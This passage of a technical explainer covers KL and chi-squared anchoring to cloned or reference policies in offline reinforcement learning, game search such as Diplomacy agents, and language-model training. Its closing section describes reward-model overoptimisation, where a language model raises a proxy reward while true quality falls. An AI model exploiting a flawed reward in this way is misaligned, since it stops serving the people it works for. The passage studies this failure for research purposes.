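| λ | Probability of C, KL | Probability of C, chi-squared | True value, KL | True value, chi-squared |
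|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.853 | 0.866 |
| 0.2 | 0.048 | 0.029 | 0.926 | 0.976 |
| 0.1 | 0.128 | 0.039 | 0.895 | 0.969 |
| 0.05 | 0.522 | 0.059 | 0.582 | 0.953 |
| 0.02 | 0.998 | 0.118 | 0.202 | 0.906 |

The same λ doesn't mean the same strength under both penalties, but chi-squared does better at its best setting (0.978 against 0.931) and is far less sensitive to a poor choice of λ. It still fails when λ is below 0.002, where it also chooses C every time.

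Huang and colleagues show how KL regularisation can fail, using an example with four actions. The anchor policy takes a safe action, worth 0.5, half the time. It takes each of two rare actions with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of recorded comparisons, and otherwise takes a fourth action worth 0. One rare action is worth 1 and the other 0, but the agent doesn't know which. With n = 100, there is a 13% chance that neither rare action appears in the recordings, and the agent may then mistake the worthless one for the valuable one. If it does and λ = 0.1, the KL-regularised policy takes the worthless rare action 60% of the time and earns 0.30 less than the safe action. With chi-squared regularisation and the same λ, the policy takes it 3.5% of the time and earns 0.017 less.

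A larger λ would prevent most of the KL penalty's loss in this state, since at λ = 0.22 the loss is only 0.08. Huang and colleagues say that a more elaborate construction extends the failure to every λ, and a short calculation shows why one might expect this. The KL penalty keeps the wrong action less likely than the safe one only if λ exceeds 1/(2·ln n), which falls very slowly as n grows. Suppose the agent also meets a state where the anchor takes two well-recorded actions equally often and their true values differ by 0.64/ln n. At any λ above 1/(2·ln n), the anchored policy loses at least 0.139/ln n there because it takes the worse action too often. This minimum loss is about 0.01 with a million recordings, and reducing it to 0.001 would take about 10⁶⁰ recordings.

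For chi-squared, Huang and colleagues prove that the loss in reward, compared with any chosen policy π, is at most of order

√(C(π) · ln(M/δ)/n),

where M is the number of candidate policies. This is a single-policy guarantee, and it concerns reward itself, not a regularised objective. The full bound has another factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, because the agent learns them from comparisons between pairs of answers. The proof also assumes that the candidates include the best regularised policy, and it requires a λ suited to C(π), which the agent does not know. A setting that ignores C(π) still works, but with C(π) in place of its square root.

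The algorithm behind this theorem, χPO, is a small change to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a KL-anchored language model directly to human comparisons. χPO keeps a KL term alongside the chi-squared term so that no answer's probability falls to zero, which makes the direct fit possible. Huang and colleagues show that DPO with an added cloning loss still fails on the same kind of example.

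### Can anchoring replace pessimism?

*Pessimism* means lowering each estimate according to its uncertainty before choosing an action. With 100 recordings of the three-action state, subtracting two standard errors turns the estimates of 1.0, 0.5 and 1.2 into about 0.86, 0.36 and 0.20. A KL-anchored policy at λ = 0.1 then earns 0.997 instead of 0.895, as much as it would earn with a correct estimate for C.

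A KL penalty alone generally cannot make up for limited coverage in a fixed dataset. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* summarises known results for the usual direction of the divergence. Without pessimism, the fast rate requires either coverage of all policies or a factor that grows exponentially with 1/λ. If the factor is exp(1/λ), it is 2.7 at λ = 1 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1. With pessimism, single-policy coverage is enough and the factor grows only polynomially. The paper proves that pessimism also gives the fast rate under single-policy coverage when the anchor comes first in the divergence. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) also describes pessimism as provably beneficial under KL-regularised objectives.

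*Demonstration-Regularized RL* appears to contradict this, because it learns rewards from human comparisons without explicit pessimism. However, it collects the comparisons from the clone's own behaviour and requires many comparisons and many demonstrations. With at least H²SA/τ demonstrations, the paper's formula sets λ to about H or more, which is as large as the total reward of a whole task. The anchored policy then can't move far from the policy that produced the comparisons, which keeps the exponential factor small but leaves less room for improvement. According to the paper, if the demonstrator is deterministic, this many demonstrations make the clone accurate to order τ, and further training doesn't improve the guarantee. If the demonstrator is random and slightly suboptimal, cloning alone guarantees only that the loss is at most about √τ, so training can still help.

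Anchoring can therefore replace pessimism when λ is large compared with the differences in value, or when the agent can gather new data to check its estimates. When the agent learns only from fixed recordings, a large improvement requires a small λ, and the agent then needs either explicit pessimism or a penalty such as chi-squared that has pessimism built in. Huang and colleagues suggest that measuring uncertainty efficiently may be the greatest barrier to explicit pessimism in language models. The chi-squared penalty avoids this measurement by using the ratio π(a)/π0(a), which the agent can compute, but the ratio reflects uncertainty only if π0 describes the policy that produced the data. For example, if the anchor is cloned from one driver and the value estimates are trained on another driver's recordings, the anchor doesn't show how often the second driver took the road through the town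 centre.

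## What do experiments on learning from logged data show?

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent only on recorded behaviour, so the agent cannot correct an overestimate, such as the one for the blocked alley behind the station, by trying the action. Researchers have tested anchoring most thoroughly in this setting.

Most of the experiments use simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". An action is a list of joint forces, so the agent can't compare every action and pick the best. Instead, it trains two neural networks. The *critic* estimates action values, and the *actor* learns to output actions with high estimated values.

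### Standard methods on fixed data

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trained DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on three fixed sets of hopper data. The first held a million steps from an agent that had trained with heavy random noise in its actions. The second came from an agent that was still training while the new DDPG agent learned from its experience. The third held a million steps from a trained expert.

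In all three cases, the agent that learned from recordings did much worse than the agent that made them. The second case is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and data, and differed only in which one chose the actions. The gap appeared in every trial. With the expert's data, the new agent soon began to take actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged.

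The proposed remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the data. The agent draws several proposals, adjusts each slightly and takes the one with the highest estimated value. This amounts to imitation if the agent draws one proposal and leaves it unadjusted, and to ordinary Q-learning if proposals and adjustments are unlimited. BCQ matched or beat the policy that produced the data in every test, although plain cloning did best on the expert's data.

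BCQ is also somewhat pessimistic. It trains two critics and builds its targets from a weighted average of their estimates that favours the lower one. With a weight of 0.75 on the lower estimate, estimates of 10 and 14 give 11 instead of the unweighted average, 12. The critics tend to disagree more about actions that the data cover poorly, so the value estimates for those actions are lowered more. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from staying near the data.

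A later comparison, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), was less favourable. It found that when a single policy had produced all the data, existing offline methods failed to outperform that policy.

### Matching support or frequencies

Suppose the driver takes the ring road and the town centre equally often, and the centre is the better route. Always taking the centre then incurs a KL penalty of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, even though the recordings contain plenty of trips by both routes. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) argue that the agent should avoid actions that the data rarely or never contain and choose freely among the rest. They call this matching the *support* of the data instead of its frequencies.

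Their algorithm, BEAR, approximates this by limiting the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of sampled actions by their similarity within each set and between the sets. With only a few samples from each policy, MMD mainly reflects whether the actions fall in the same region. BEAR also uses the lowest estimate from several critics when it improves the policy.

Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on data from random, half-trained and near-optimal policies, with five training runs each. The pattern fits the idea that missing actions cause the failure:

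- On random data, a standard algorithm with no anchor often did well. Random behaviour tries every action, so no action is missing.
- On near-optimal data, the standard algorithm failed and BCQ did well. In a separate test with expert data, adding more recordings did not help the standard algorithm.
- On data from half-trained policies, BEAR beat BCQ and the standard algorithm by large margins. BCQ often performed about as well as cloning.

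In the same study, a KL penalty did worse than the MMD limit on data from a half-trained policy, even after careful tuning. But Kumar and colleagues report that BEAR's performance sometimes declined in long training runs, and *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that BEAR was numerically unstable on some narrower datasets.

### Does the choice of penalty matter?

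Wu and colleagues built a common framework, behaviour-regularised actor-critic (BRAC), that let them change one part of an algorithm at a time. They collected a million steps for each of 20 datasets, covering four simulated robots and five levels or kinds of action noise. For each variant and robot, they tried all 30 combinations of six learning rates and five anchoring strengths.

After this tuning, the MMD, two ways of calculating the KL divergence, and the Wasserstein distance all performed about equally well. MMD's apparent advantage over KL could come from tuning alone. Wu and colleagues note that a KL penalty would have looked worse with the settings that were best for MMD.

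Two other choices had more effect. A single critic sometimes failed to learn a good policy, for example with the walker, while taking the lower of two estimates worked well. Putting the penalty inside the value estimates also did slightly better than applying it only to the actor. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes the target for this version as

r + γ · (Q(s′,a′) − c · F(a′,â′)),

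where a′ is the agent's next action, â′ is the recorded one, F measures the difference between them and c is the penalty weight. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, the next estimate is 50 and the penalty is 3. The target is then 47.5 instead of 50.5. The penalty lowers the value of any action that leads to states where the agent departs from the data, so it works partly as pessimism.

The tuning also inflates these results, because Wu and colleagues chose the best settings by running the policies in the simulator, which an agent limited to logged data can't do. They tested whether the critic's estimates could guide the choice instead, but the estimates predicted performance poorly even when training was stable. Likewise, the estimated value in the three-action example kept rising as the true value fell.

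### A cloning term and little else

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed most of this machinery. They started from TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm, and added a behavioural-cloning (BC) term to the actor's objective. The result, TD3+BC, chooses the policy that maximises the average over recorded states and actions of

w · Q(s,π(s)) − (π(s) − a)².

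Here π(s) is the single action the policy takes in state s, and a is the recorded action. Fujimoto and Gu write the weight w as λ. It multiplies the value instead of the penalty, so a larger w means weaker anchoring. For two Gaussian policies of equal width, the KL divergence is also proportional to the squared distance between their average actions, so this objective closely resembles the KL-regularised one.

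The weight is

w = α / (average of |Q(s,a)| over the data),

with α = 2.5 in the main experiments. Without this scaling, the balance would depend on the units of the reward. For actions between −1 and 1, the cloning term for each joint is at most 4, whereas the value could be 5 or 5,000.

A short calculation shows what the scaling does. For an action with one component, let ā be the average recorded action in a state, and let Q′ be the slope of the critic's estimate at the chosen action. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

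π(s) = ā + α · Q′ / (2 × average |Q|).

If the average value is 200 and the slope is 16, the agent moves 0.1 away from the average recorded action. If an error raises the slope to 24, it moves 0.15 away. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change these distances, because the slope and the average value both grow tenfold.

Adding 200 to every value estimate halves TD3+BC's departure from the recorded action, from 0.1 to 0.05, so a general overestimate makes the agent more cautious. The drawback is that the agent can also become more cautious when a change in reward leaves the best policy the same. For example, in a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at every step adds 100 to every value, and TD3+BC then moves only 0.067 from the recorded action.

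Fujimoto and Gu tested the method on 15 datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. The table averages their published scores over the three robots. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is a pessimistic method that lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data.

| Source of the data | Cloning | BRAC (actor penalty) | CQL | TD3+BC |
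|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 4.2 | 11.8 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Half-trained policy | 26.0 | 49.3 | 46.3 | 74.0 |
| Everything recorded while training that policy | 20.9 | 15.3 | 28.8 | 33.3 |
| Half-trained and expert policies | 56.4 | 14.9 | 68.9 | 103.7 |
| Expert policy | 90.9 | 3.4 | 99.1 | 107.9 |

TD3+BC scored 979 in total, about the same as the best earlier method in the comparison, and trained in less than half the time. Removing the cloning term ruined performance except on some of the random data. Changing α from 2 to 3 made almost no difference, but performance on some tasks declined at α = 1, where imitation is stronger, and at α = 4, where it is weaker. An intermediate strength therefore worked best on those tasks, as the derivations predict, although the tests covered only a fourfold range of α.

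The low BRAC scores on expert data come from earlier publications and don't show that BRAC's kind of penalty must fail on such data. Published scores for the same method can differ greatly. For the walker with mixed half-trained and expert data, Fujimoto and Gu list −0.3 for BRAC with an actor penalty, while the later BRAC+ paper lists 76.9.

The trained policies were also less reliable than their average scores suggest. When Fujimoto and Gu ran each policy ten times, the worst run was often far below the average, for TD3+BC as well as for the other offline methods. Policies trained by trial and error varied much less. Since TD3+BC always takes the same action in the same state, random action choice can't explain the difference. Fujimoto and Gu suggest that the agents reach states missing from the data and generalise badly there.

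TD3+BC doesn't test anchoring alone either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it inherits TD3's rule of using the smaller of two critics' estimates, which reduces overestimation before the cloning term has any effect.

### Values can diverge near the data

Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna (2021), in *BRAC+*, show that keeping the policy close to the data doesn't always keep the value estimates under control. Their theorem follows one round of training, in which the agent updates its policy and then its critic:

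1. The new policy has a higher average value than the old one under the old critic, provided the old policy was not already a local maximum.
2. The critic then changes by some amount at each action. If the new policy is close to the behaviour in the data, the average change under the new policy is close to the average change on recorded actions.
3. If the average rise on recorded actions exceeds the possible difference between those two averages, the estimate also rises under the new policy.
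4. Both steps have now raised the estimated value of the agent's own policy.

In the paper, step 3 requires the average rise to exceed √(KL/2) times the largest change at any action. At a divergence of 0.02 nats, this threshold is a tenth of the largest change. If the critic's estimates rise at some actions and fall at others, the general form of the inequality doubles the threshold. If the conditions hold in every round, the estimates keep rising.

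The theorem alone doesn't prove divergence, because a rising sequence can level off and estimates also rise when a policy really improves. A small example shows how divergence can happen. Suppose one state always leads back to itself and gives a reward of 1 whatever the agent does. With γ = 0.99, its true value is 100. Every recorded action is 0, and the critic has the form Q(a) = θ·(1 + 0.2a), which wrongly assigns higher values to larger actions. The recorded data can't correct this slope because it contains only one action.

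If the anchor lets the agent move a distance d from the recorded action, each update sets

θ ← 1 + 0.99 · θ · (1 + 0.2d).

The estimate of the recorded action settles at the following values.

| Distance from the recorded action, d | Final estimate (true value 100) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 125 |
| 0.025 | 198 |
| 0.05 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | grows without limit |

The agent stays within d of the data, but every update multiplies the same small extrapolation error. Stronger anchoring helps, and the distance at which the estimates diverge depends on the critic's slope. At d = 0.1, reducing the slope term from 0.2 to 0.05 brings the final estimate back to 198.

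BRAC+ uses this idea. It penalises steep slopes in the critic at the agent's actions, more strongly where the policy is further from the data. Without this penalty, value estimates diverged on three of six datasets, and performance on most tasks began to fall after some training. The penalty can also suppress correct generalisation, which Zhang and colleagues give as the reason for worse results in one hopper test.

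Their full results also include an offline version of soft actor-critic (SAC), which doesn't constrain its policy to stay close to the data. The table shows average scores for the same three robots.

| Source of the data | Cloning | SAC, no anchor | BRAC (value penalty) | BRAC+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 4.5 | 15.3 | 15.1 | 14.7 |
| Half-trained policy | 23.9 | −0.9 | 52.8 | 55.0 |
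| Everything recorded while training that policy | 20.5 | 1.0 | 16.4 | 55.0 |
| Half-trained and expert policies | 51.4 | 1.1 | 41.4 | 97.6 |

The agent without an anchor did as well as the anchored ones on random data and failed on every other kind of data, as in the experiments by Kumar and colleagues. BRAC+ improved most on the two kinds of data that mix several policies.

Mixed data may also explain why results differ across studies on the best measure of departure. If some recordings steer left around an obstacle and others steer right, steering straight ahead has a small MMD from the mixture but is almost absent from the data. The KL divergence penalises that action heavily. In the BRAC+ experiments, MMD failed to beat cloning on two datasets that combined half-trained and expert behaviour, and the two measures did about equally well on several others. Each of Wu and colleagues' datasets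 came from one underlying policy with added noise, so the two measures had less chance to differ in this way.

### Improving the policy only once

Most offline methods repeatedly choose overestimated actions during training and spread the errors by bootstrapping. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2021) prevents this spread by improving the policy only once.

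Their critic estimates the value of continuing to behave as in the recordings. Its target is

r + γ · Q(s′,a′),

where a′ is the action actually recorded in the next state. The target contains no maximum and never uses the value of an unrecorded action. When training ends, the agent acts greedily on the finished estimates.

In the earlier example, the van's estimate for the town centre was 42 parcels because the update used the alley's false value of 36 at the station. Suppose the driver always took the best recorded action there, worth 33. The new target gives 6 + 33 = 39, so the van correctly chooses the ring road, worth 40. Estimating the recorded behaviour thus stops the error from spreading to the town centre, but a van starting at the station would still choose the alley, because the final choice is greedy and 36 exceeds 33.

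Gulcehre and colleagues therefore add a second component, which trains the critic to rank recorded actions above all others by a margin. Recordings with high total reward count more, so the critic doesn't just rate the most common actions highest. This ranking is a form of pessimism about actions missing from the data. They report that the combined method reduced overestimation by orders of magnitude and outperformed other offline methods on a set of Atari games. The advantage of improving the policy only once was clearest with little data.

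That result supports the view that repeated maximisation causes much of the damage. It doesn't isolate the effect of a KL anchor, since the method has no cloned policy and no penalty for deviating from one.

A single improvement step can also miss a better policy. Suppose the driver at the station takes an action worth 35 half the time and one worth 25 the other half. The average is 30, so the critic's estimate for the town centre is 36, and the van takes the ring road, which is worth 40. If the choice at the station were improved too, the town centre would be worth 41. Gulcehre and colleagues acknowledge that one step doesn't guarantee an optimal policy, and they give conditions under which it is enough.

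### Good policies from wrong rewards

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li et al., 2023) found that offline agents trained on rewards that were zero everywhere or the negative of the true reward still learned policies that performed well on many benchmark datasets. If anchoring helps by limiting the effect of value errors, agents trained on such useless rewards should do no better than their anchor. The paper attributes the agents' performance to pessimism combined with biases in how people collect data.

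A pessimistic agent has a reason to stay within the data even when every recorded reward is zero. Suppose it assigns a reward of −1 to each unrecorded step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. A route that stays within the recordings has a value of 0, while a route that leaves them for good after three steps has a value of −(0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + …), or −7.29. The agent therefore chooses the first route, even though it has learned nothing about the task from the rewards.

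Whether that route is also good depends on the recordings. If the firm keeps only recordings of the driver's successful mornings, a van that stays close to what they show will tend to drive well. Recordings of a walking robot can have a similar bias, because an episode may end when the robot falls, so the long episodes are those in which it walked successfully. An agent that tries to remain in recorded states for as long as possible then learns to stay upright.

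Anchoring alone predicts something different. With zero rewards and exact values, the anchored policy is identical to the anchor, whatever the value of λ. With negated rewards, it can do no better than the anchor on the true reward. The anchored policy must score at least as well as the anchor on the negated objective, and the anchor pays no penalty. Therefore

true reward of the anchored policy ≤ true reward of the anchor − λ · KL,

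with the KL divergence added up over the task. In the three-action example, exact but negated values with λ = 0.2 give a policy that earns 0.51, compared with 0.75 for pure imitation. At λ = 1, it earns 0.68.

Cloning is therefore the right comparison for a wrong-reward experiment. Strong anchoring could explain why an agent trained on negated rewards does about as well as its clone, but if the agent clearly beats the clone, the gain must come from something else, such as pessimism, the bias in the data or a lucky error in the estimates.

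The same alternative explanations apply to good results obtained with correct rewards. BCQ, BEAR and TD3+BC all keep the policy close to the data and make some use of the lowest of several value estimates. Their benchmark scores show that these combinations work on those datasets, but measuring how much protection came from the imitation penalty would require experiments that vary the penalty and the pessimism separately and include datasets without a helpful bias.

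### Noise in the recordings

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup also tested BCQ on 100,000 steps from an expert that took a random action 30% of the time and had heavy noise added to its other actions. Cloning and the standard reinforcement-learning algorithms did poorly. BCQ did much better than the noisy expert, which suggests it could use the value estimates to separate good actions from bad ones.

This is evidence about unreliable demonstrations. It doesn't directly test the noise bounds, because the corruption affected the actions and left the rewards correct. The corrupted actions also made the data cover the consequences of more actions. Wu and colleagues' datasets, which contain different amounts of action noise, have the same limitation.

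Noise in recorded rewards would behave differently from the noise in G-learning, where each new visit brought a fresh sample. A fixed dataset contains one reward for each recorded step, so if a faulty scanner added two parcels to one trip, every pass through the data would repeat that error. More training can't average this out, but more recordings of the same choice can. A direct test would add noise of known size to the rewards, vary the anchoring strength and measure the true performance for each combination of noise and strength. The TD3+BC study varied the strength but left the rewards unchanged.

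The formula for the action TD3+BC chooses gives a testable prediction that halving α should halve the change in the action caused by reward noise, if the noise changes the critic's slope by a fixed amount and leaves the average value roughly the same. Halving α also halves the useful part of the agent's departure from the recorded actions, so the best α should become smaller as the noise grows.

### Combining anchors with pessimism

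Recent work still uses TD3+BC as a starting point. The 2026 paper on pessimistic auxiliary policies by Fan Zhang, Baoru Huang and Xin Zhang, whose account of accumulating error appeared earlier, adds its method to TD3+BC and to Diffusion-QL, an offline method with a more flexible policy. The anchor to the data remains, but the agent uses slightly different actions when it trains its networks. Zhang and colleagues move each action a short distance in the direction that most increases a cautious estimate of its value:

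average of the two critics − β × half the difference between them.

Every test used β = 1, which makes this expression equal to the lower estimate when there are two critics. If the critics give 10 and 14, the average is 12 and half the difference is 2, which leaves 10. The cautious estimate therefore uses the same information as TD3's rule, but it now also influences which actions the agent uses in training. The distance moved shrinks to zero as training proceeds.

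The paper reports that this change improves both methods on D4RL, so the cloning term had left some avoidable error. But the change depends on the critics disagreeing. If both value the blocked alley at 36, their difference is zero and the cautious estimate is also 36.

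## What do experiments in games and language models show?

Game-playing programs search ahead and estimate the value of the positions they reach, so errors in those estimates can also mislead them. Jacob and colleagues anchored this kind of search to policies cloned from human games. Language-model training also tests anchoring, because the reward often comes from a learned model or an automatic checker that makes mistakes.

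### Anchored search in chess and Go

In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many lines of play from the current position. At each position along a line, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · π0(a|s) · √N(s) / (N(s,a) + 1),

where Q(s,a) is the estimated result of the move, π0 is the clone of human play, N(s) is the number of choices the search has made at that position, and N(s,a) is the number of times it chose this move. The second term steers the search towards moves that humans favour and shrinks as the search tries each one. Grill and colleagues showed in 2020 that the resulting move frequencies approximately maximise estimated value minus a KL penalty. The setting c has the role of λ.

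The table shows the percentage of human moves that each version predicted correctly, using 50 simulated lines per move. Each chess clone learned from players in a narrow rating band, and the Go clone learned from professional games.

| Human players | Clone alone | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
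| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

Standard errors are about 0.1 points or less. Search predicted humans better than the clone did when it was moderately anchored, but worse when it was weakly anchored. The best c was lower for the stronger chess players, perhaps because they plan more deeply.

These figures measure resemblance to humans, not reward. A weakly anchored search can miss the human's move because a value estimate was wrong or because the search found a better move. Jacob and colleagues also played 1,000 games per setting between the search and the clone alone. Some settings won more than 90% of the time while predicting human moves better than the clone did, so the value estimates improve on imitation alone. But testing whether the anchor protects against errors in those estimates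 would require matches against a search without an anchor.

### piKL in Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues made that comparison in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. All players reveal their orders at the same time, and a unit can support another player's unit. In the "no-press" version the players can't send messages, so they can cooperate only through their moves. The anchored search method, piKL, works as follows on each turn:

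1. The clone proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player. An action consists of one order for every unit the player has.
2. A value network, also trained on human games, estimates each player's final score after a given combination of actions.
3. The program repeatedly samples an action for every player and updates Q(a), the average estimated score of each action against the others' sampled choices.
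4. Each player's policy becomes proportional to exp((Q(a) + λ·ln π0(a))/(κ + λ)), where κ shrinks towards zero as the search continues. At κ = 0 this is the usual anchored policy, π0(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ).

The seven players' scores in a game add up to 1, so the average score is 1/7, or 0.143. If the clone takes one action a fiftieth as often as another, then at λ = 0.1 the rarer action's estimated value must be 0.39 higher for the two to become equally likely. That is more than most players score in a game. At λ = 0.001, a difference of 0.004 is enough, so the anchor matters only when two actions are close in value.

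Jacob and colleagues tested each version in 700 games against six copies of the clone. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human moves as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much. With milder anchoring, at λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than unregularised search and predicted human moves about 6% better.

A second test drew all seven players at random from a pool of eight agents. piKL with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9% ± 0.7, and the unregularised RMBot averaged 31.3% ± 0.7. If the two averages are independent, the gap is about 1.6 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The uncertainty may be larger still, because the players divide a fixed total and one agent's good result tends to lower another's. RMBot also finds an equilibrium by a different method, regret matching, so the penalty isn't the only difference between the two agents.

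Better networks raised scores much more than anchoring, which added at most 1.6 points. SearchBot, an earlier agent that works much like RMBot but uses older networks, averaged 13.4% in the same pool. The newer networks more than doubled that score.

Even the unregularised agents in these tests had some protection, because they considered only actions that the clone proposed. The search would probably never consider a bizarre action whose value was greatly overestimated. The experiments therefore measure the effect of adding a KL penalty when the available actions are already limited, not when the search covers every legal action.

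### Value errors or coordination?

Anchoring could have helped in Diplomacy for two reasons, which the experiments don't separate. The value network learned from human games, so its estimates may be poor in positions that humans rarely reach, and anchoring keeps the agent away from them. Anchoring may also help the agent coordinate. A support order is useful only if the other unit moves as expected, and an agent that plays like a human can cooperate more easily with human-like players. piKL applies the same λ to every player in its search, so anchoring also improves its predictions of what the others will do.

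*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a later agent, Diplodocus, which replaces piKL's single λ with a range of values. During the search, each simulated player draws a λ of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses its own action with λ = 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it uses larger values to vary its openings.

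At λ = 0.0001, an action that the clone takes a fiftieth as often as another needs an estimated value only 0.0004 higher to become equally likely. The penalty therefore barely restrains the agent's own choice, and mainly affects its model of the other players and its training. Strong play by such an agent is better evidence that the penalty helps with coordination than that it protects against value errors.

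An earlier agent, DORA, which learned by playing against itself without human data, provides similar evidence. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where there is nobody to cooperate with, but it played the seven-player game poorly with agents other than itself. Poor value estimates alone don't readily explain why its performance depended on the other players, although the two-player game may also be easier to learn.

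### The Diplodocus tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues trained Diplodocus by self-play, starting from networks trained to imitate human play. The search used a fixed clone of human play as its anchor throughout training. The Low version trained with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and the High version with 0.01 and 0.1. The table compares both versions with three other agents, first in a pool of programs and then in a tournament with humans.

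| Agent | Use of human play in training | Score in the pool | Score against humans | Tournament rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchored | 29% ± 1 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| Diplodocus-High | Anchored | 28% ± 1 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| BRBot | Unanchored agent against clones | 18% ± 1 | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DNVI | Starts from a clone, no penalty | 15% ± 1 | Did not play | – |
| DORA | None | 13% ± 1 | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

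The tournament consisted of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had six humans and one agent, and the humans didn't know which player was the agent. Four agents played 50 games each. The ranks use Elo ratings, which adjust for opponents' strength and starting positions, and cover the 43 participants who played at least five games.

Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the error margins are too wide to conclude that Diplodocus beats the best humans, or that it clearly beats BRBot. Diplodocus-High's four-point lead over BRBot is about 0.7 standard errors. Its 14-point lead over DORA is about 2.8 standard errors, but the two agents differ in much more than the penalty. The contractor that ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

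DNVI is a closer comparison in the pool. Like Diplodocus, it started from human imitation and used the same network architecture, but its search had no KL penalty. It drifted away from human play during training and scored about half as much as Diplodocus. However, the pool favours human-like play, since five of its eight fixed agents used Diplodocus's search method.

The tournament paper does not test a range of values for a single λ. The closest comparison is between the Low and High versions, whose smaller λ values differ by a factor of 100. Their scores differ by at most one point in either test. Both versions used the same search settings during play, so this comparison concerns only training.

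In another comparison, switching from unregularised to anchored search during play greatly improved the score in the pool when the networks had been trained by anchored self-play, but hardly changed it when they had been trained only on human games. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute the improvement to the value estimates, which training under anchored play made accurate for games among strong, human-like players. If the penalty's main benefit were to correct for errors in any value network, the switch should also have helped the networks trained only on human games.

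### The reference model as an anchor

In language-model training, the prompt is the state and the whole answer can count as a single action. The model receives a reward for each answer, minus a penalty for departing from a *reference model*. This penalty is often λ·ln(π(answer)/π0(answer)), where π and π0 give the answer's probability under the trained and reference models. At λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.23 for an answer that is ten times as likely under the trained model as under the reference model.

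How closely the reference model fits the definition of an anchor policy depends on its training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, started from GPT-3 models that they had fine-tuned on answers written by people. This is behavioural cloning that starts from a model trained on general text. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, began with Qwen-2.5-3B, a general language model. Such a model imitates the people who wrote its training text, mistakes included, rather than a demonstrator chosen for skill at the task. A reference model already trained with reinforcement learning is even further from a behavioural clone. The algebra is the same in every case, but the performance lost to anchoring depends on how much probability the reference model gives to good answers.

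### When the proxy keeps rising and true reward falls

Gao and colleagues measured how far a language model can optimise a learned reward before its true performance declines. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller reward models on those labels to provide a proxy reward. They then trained language models to maximise the proxy reward and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

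As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, the proxy reward kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. With d = √KL, the curve

R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d)

fitted the gain in true reward, where α and β are constants for a given reward model. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its curve was d·(α − β·d).

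The first curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and the second at d = α/(2β). If d and the curve's height are each divided by their values at the peak, the shape of each curve does not depend on α or β.

| KL, as a multiple of KL at the peak | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning | Share of peak gain, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 91% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% |
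| 4 | 61% | 0% |

Stopping somewhat too early is therefore safer than stopping too late. Under reinforcement learning, stopping at a quarter of the ideal KL loses 15% of the possible gain, while continuing to four times the ideal loses 39%. The first formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

Independent, well-behaved noise can't explain the decline. If the true reward and the noise are both Gaussian with equal variance, half of every increase in the proxy is a real improvement, so the true reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to systematic error in answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward peaked later. More data also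 helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

The experiments above used no KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues varied its weight in a separate set. A stronger penalty made the model settle at a smaller KL from its starting point, much as stopping the training early would. At equal KL, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the true reward.

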